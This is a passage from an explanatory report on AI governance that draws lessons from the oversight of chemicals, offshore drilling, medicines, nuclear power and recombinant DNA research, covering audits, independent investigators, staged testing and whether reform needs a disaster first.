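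From about 2005 the American association required outside auditors to certify members' management systems, so companies could no longer just declare that they were following the codes. But these auditors check whether a company has suitable procedures and uses them, so a certificate does not prove that emissions have fallen. Illinois's audits of AI companies will have much the same limit. Both pollution studies cover the years before certification, so they cannot show whether it helped.

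Congress also responded to Bhopal, with a 1986 law that required American factories to report their toxic releases plant by plant. The government published the figures, and researchers used them to measure the programme's effect. Nobody outside the industry could have done so if chemical companies had filed confidential reports and the public had seen only an annual summary, as will happen with AI incidents in California.

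### Deepwater Horizon and the agency that collected the money

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and policed safety on the rigs. The department set up the agency in 1982 after an inquiry into poor collection of royalties, according to the congressional *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the Oil Spill Commission's finding that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". The agency also lacked money and expertise.

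The agency took many of its technical rules from the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote standards for the industry and also lobbied for it. Industry officials told the Oil Spill Commission that these standards increasingly required only what almost any company could already do. For years the institute also resisted a proposed rule requiring every operator to run a full safety management system, although many of the same companies already used one in the North Sea.

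On 20 April 2010 a crew on the Deepwater Horizon rig was preparing to leave a new BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. The cement at the bottom was supposed to keep oil and gas out of the well. Earlier mixtures had repeatedly failed the contractor's laboratory tests, and the crew misread a pressure test that should have revealed the leak. Gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Federal rules did not require the pressure test or any meaningful testing of the cement.

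BP thought it had been getting safer because its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. But these figures were a poor measure of the risk of an explosion, as a 2005 blast that killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery had shown. The Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal investigator, found that BP had rewarded managers for preventing ordinary workplace injuries while neglecting the hazards that could destroy a plant. An AI company could make a similar mistake by counting how often its chatbot refuses harmful requests while leaving its test environments poorly sealed.

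The board issued its warning three years before Deepwater Horizon. BP hired an expert to monitor its progress, but only at its American refineries. Investigators can explain an accident well and still lack the power to make a company apply the lesson elsewhere.

The commission's best evidence that oversight matters is that, from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers' death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. Britain had required safety cases since the aftermath of Piper Alpha, and other European countries had also moved away from long lists of detailed rules. The danger of the job is a poor explanation for the gap, because working conditions in the North Sea are no easier. Differences in equipment, training and reporting may account for part of it.

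Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* reports that the government broke up the agency a month after the spill began. In 2011 the Interior Department gave safety and leasing to separate bureaus but kept both within the department. The commission had wanted a more independent safety agency, completely separate from leasing, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. The commission also proposed an industry body like INPO. The American Petroleum Institute founded a safety centre in 2011 but kept it within its own organisation, so the industry's lobbyist remained close to the industry's standards.

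The Minerals Management Service had a conflict of interest because the government wanted oil revenue, not because the agency depended on fees from oil companies that could take their business elsewhere. An AI regulator could have the same problem if it belonged to a department responsible for promoting American technology, even if it received no money from AI companies.

### Medicines, from thalidomide to Vioxx

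In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine dissolved in a poisonous chemical, and more than 100 people died. In response, Congress passed a law the next year requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. The law's serious weakness was that a company could normally start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

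This arrangement faced a test with thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women for nausea. In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it. Frances Kelsey, who handled the application at the FDA, found the evidence inadequate and repeatedly asked for more, which restarted the review period each time. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. It had harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide.

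Kelsey's persistence protected most American families from thalidomide, but it could not stop Richardson-Merrell from distributing the drug before approval. The company had given more than two million tablets to over 1,000 doctors as experimental samples, with little control over who took them. At least 17 American babies were born with defects linked to the drug, and some of their mothers had obtained it abroad.

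The 1962 law that followed closed both gaps. It required companies to wait for FDA approval before selling a drug, and to show through proper trials that the drug worked as well as that it was safe. It also gave the FDA power over the trials themselves. Under the older law, thalidomide stayed off the American market largely because one official refused to let the deadline pass. Like that older law, Amodei's June proposal for AI would not make companies wait for approval.

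Drug companies now get permission in stages:

1. **Before human tests**, the company submits laboratory and animal results, and the FDA has 30 days in which it can stop the trial.
2. **Phase 1** usually gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people, mainly to look for side effects and find a safe dose.
3. **Phase 2** involves up to several hundred patients and gives early evidence of whether the drug works.
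4. **Phase 3** compares it with another treatment or a placebo in hundreds or thousands of patients.
5. **After approval**, the company must report side effects, and the FDA can require further studies.

Each stage of drug testing exposes more people only after the previous one has produced some evidence. The FDA therefore has a say long before a drug goes on sale. Supporters of controls on the internal use of AI models want similarly early oversight. An AI company could follow the same sequence by testing a model in a sealed environment, then letting a few employees use it, then a limited group of customers. The stages would have to be much shorter than in medicine, where testing often takes years.

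The law removed many ineffective products. Reviewers re-examined drugs that the FDA had cleared between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 had found 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. But stricter rules may also have kept good drugs from patients. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs a year had fallen by more than half after the law passed, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. His critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and had also happened in other countries.

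Even large trials miss some dangers. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. It is also hard to notice when a drug causes extra cases of a common illness, since each patient might have fallen ill anyway.

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller from Merck, in 1999. A trial published the next year found several times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on an older painkiller. Merck argued that the older drug protected the heart, and kept selling Vioxx while the FDA negotiated with the company over the label warning. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo showed about twice the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A team led by FDA scientist David Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United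 States.

Graham told the Senate that the officials who monitored drugs after sale had too little independence from those who had approved them. Aviation avoids this conflict by separating the NTSB from the FAA. Congress did not create a separate investigator for medicines, but in 2007 it gave the FDA more power to order new studies and change warnings after approval.

### What successful oversight had in common

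| Overseer | Strongest sanction | How it saw inside companies | Who paid | Permanent independent investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC and INPO | The NRC can shut a reactor | Resident inspectors and visiting INPO teams | Companies, through compulsory fees and INPO dues | No |
| Responsible Care before certification | Expulsion from the trade association | Companies assessed themselves | Members | The Chemical Safety Board, from 1998 |
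| Minerals Management Service | It could stop drilling | Visiting inspectors | The government, which also wanted oil revenue | None that routinely covered drilling |
| FDA since 1962 | It can refuse or withdraw approval | Trial data and factory inspections | The government and, since 1992, company fees | No |

Four industries are too few to prove which feature of oversight matters most, especially as several features changed at once. The Minerals Management Service could stop drilling and still failed, so legal power is not enough without the staff and the willingness to use it. Self-assessment worked badly in Responsible Care, but inspectors at Davis-Besse also missed a problem in a plant where they worked every day.

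The source of an overseer's money seems to matter less than who controls it. Companies pay much of the cost of the NRC and the FDA, but no single company can cut either agency's budget by refusing to pay. A compulsory levy on AI companies could work the same way.

Voluntary oversight depended most on whether one company's accident threatened the whole industry. American electric utilities accepted intrusive inspections of their reactors by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, but relied on a much looser voluntary plan for the toxic ash from their coal plants. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released over a billion gallons of coal ash. It belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also runs nuclear plants and is a member of INPO. Unlike a nuclear accident, a coal-ash spill did not threaten to close every plant of its kind in the country, and no federal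 regulator backed the voluntary plan.

One AI company's failure can hurt or help the others. It can cause public anger that leads to laws binding all of them, but it can also send customers to a rival. A liability pool like the nuclear industry's would give each company a financial reason to worry about the others' safety. The pool would work best if insurers could judge the risk, which is still difficult for AI.

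Nuclear power improved without a permanent independent investigator, but the evidence from Vioxx and Texas City still favours separating those who check a product from those with a stake in it. The US Navy has taken this separation furthest. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, killing 129 people, the Navy divided responsibility among three groups. Managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a technical authority has accepted, and a safety authority checks that everyone complies. The Navy had been losing a submarine outside combat about every three years, but by 2011 it had lost none that this system had certified.

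### Whether a disaster has to come first

All these reforms followed deaths or a very public failure. The industry founded INPO after Three Mile Island, and nuclear operators founded its worldwide counterpart after Chernobyl in 1986 (American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, 2026). If AI follows this pattern, governments will create a strong regulator only after a disaster.

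The pattern of reform following disaster is partly an illusion, because people remember those reforms better than precautions that prevented disasters. The best-known exception comes from biology. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments required better-sealed laboratories or microbes that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments were ruled out.

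The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much American research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. It could cut off a scientist's funding, and it took grants away from Martin Cline of the University of California after he tried gene therapy on patients abroad in 1980 without the necessary permission. It relaxed the rules as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared, and no known epidemic has resulted from the research.

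Asilomar had advantages that AI lacks. Most of the researchers worked at universities and depended on public money, and the biotechnology industry hardly existed. Frontier AI companies have private investors and expect large profits, so a government funding agency has little influence over them. The scientists were also motivated by the hope of avoiding stricter laws. Their research still drew public attention. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents examined the risks. The panel let it continue with extra precautions.

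Civil nuclear power is an even stronger exception. Congress required licences for private reactors in 1954, before the country had a commercial one. But the world had already seen what atomic bombs could do, and the government controlled the technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several describe how the shock of the bomb led governments to consider international control of dangerous nuclear work, an idea that would normally have seemed naive. The opportunity lasted only a few years, and the main American plan failed as relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

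Even when reform followed a disaster, people had often prepared it beforehand. The government had tested resident inspectors before Three Mile Island. Senator Estes Kefauver had introduced his drug bill before Americans heard about thalidomide, and it was struggling until they did. Officials had spent years trying to require safety management systems on oil rigs before the Interior Department did so in September 2010. The disasters won support for existing proposals, so work on an AI regulator may be useful even while Congress is unwilling to create one.

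The first AI laws passed without a disaster to prompt them, but none of the three American state laws lets an official stop a release. The federal government has intervened more forcefully without a new law. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a set of proposals from the advocacy group ARI, claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified grounds. If so, companies can have a release blocked but cannot learn from published rules how to avoid it.

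The security incidents of summer 2026 led the companies to take voluntary precautions and added to the pressure for a safety bill in the Senate. By early December, however, they had not led to a federal duty to report near misses or an independent body to investigate them. The nuclear industry also had a warning in 1977, from an incident that harmed nobody, and no organisation made sure that operators at other plants heard about it. INPO has done this since 1979. It collects reports from every American nuclear plant, sends warnings to all of them, and checks during its visits that they have acted on the most serious warnings.
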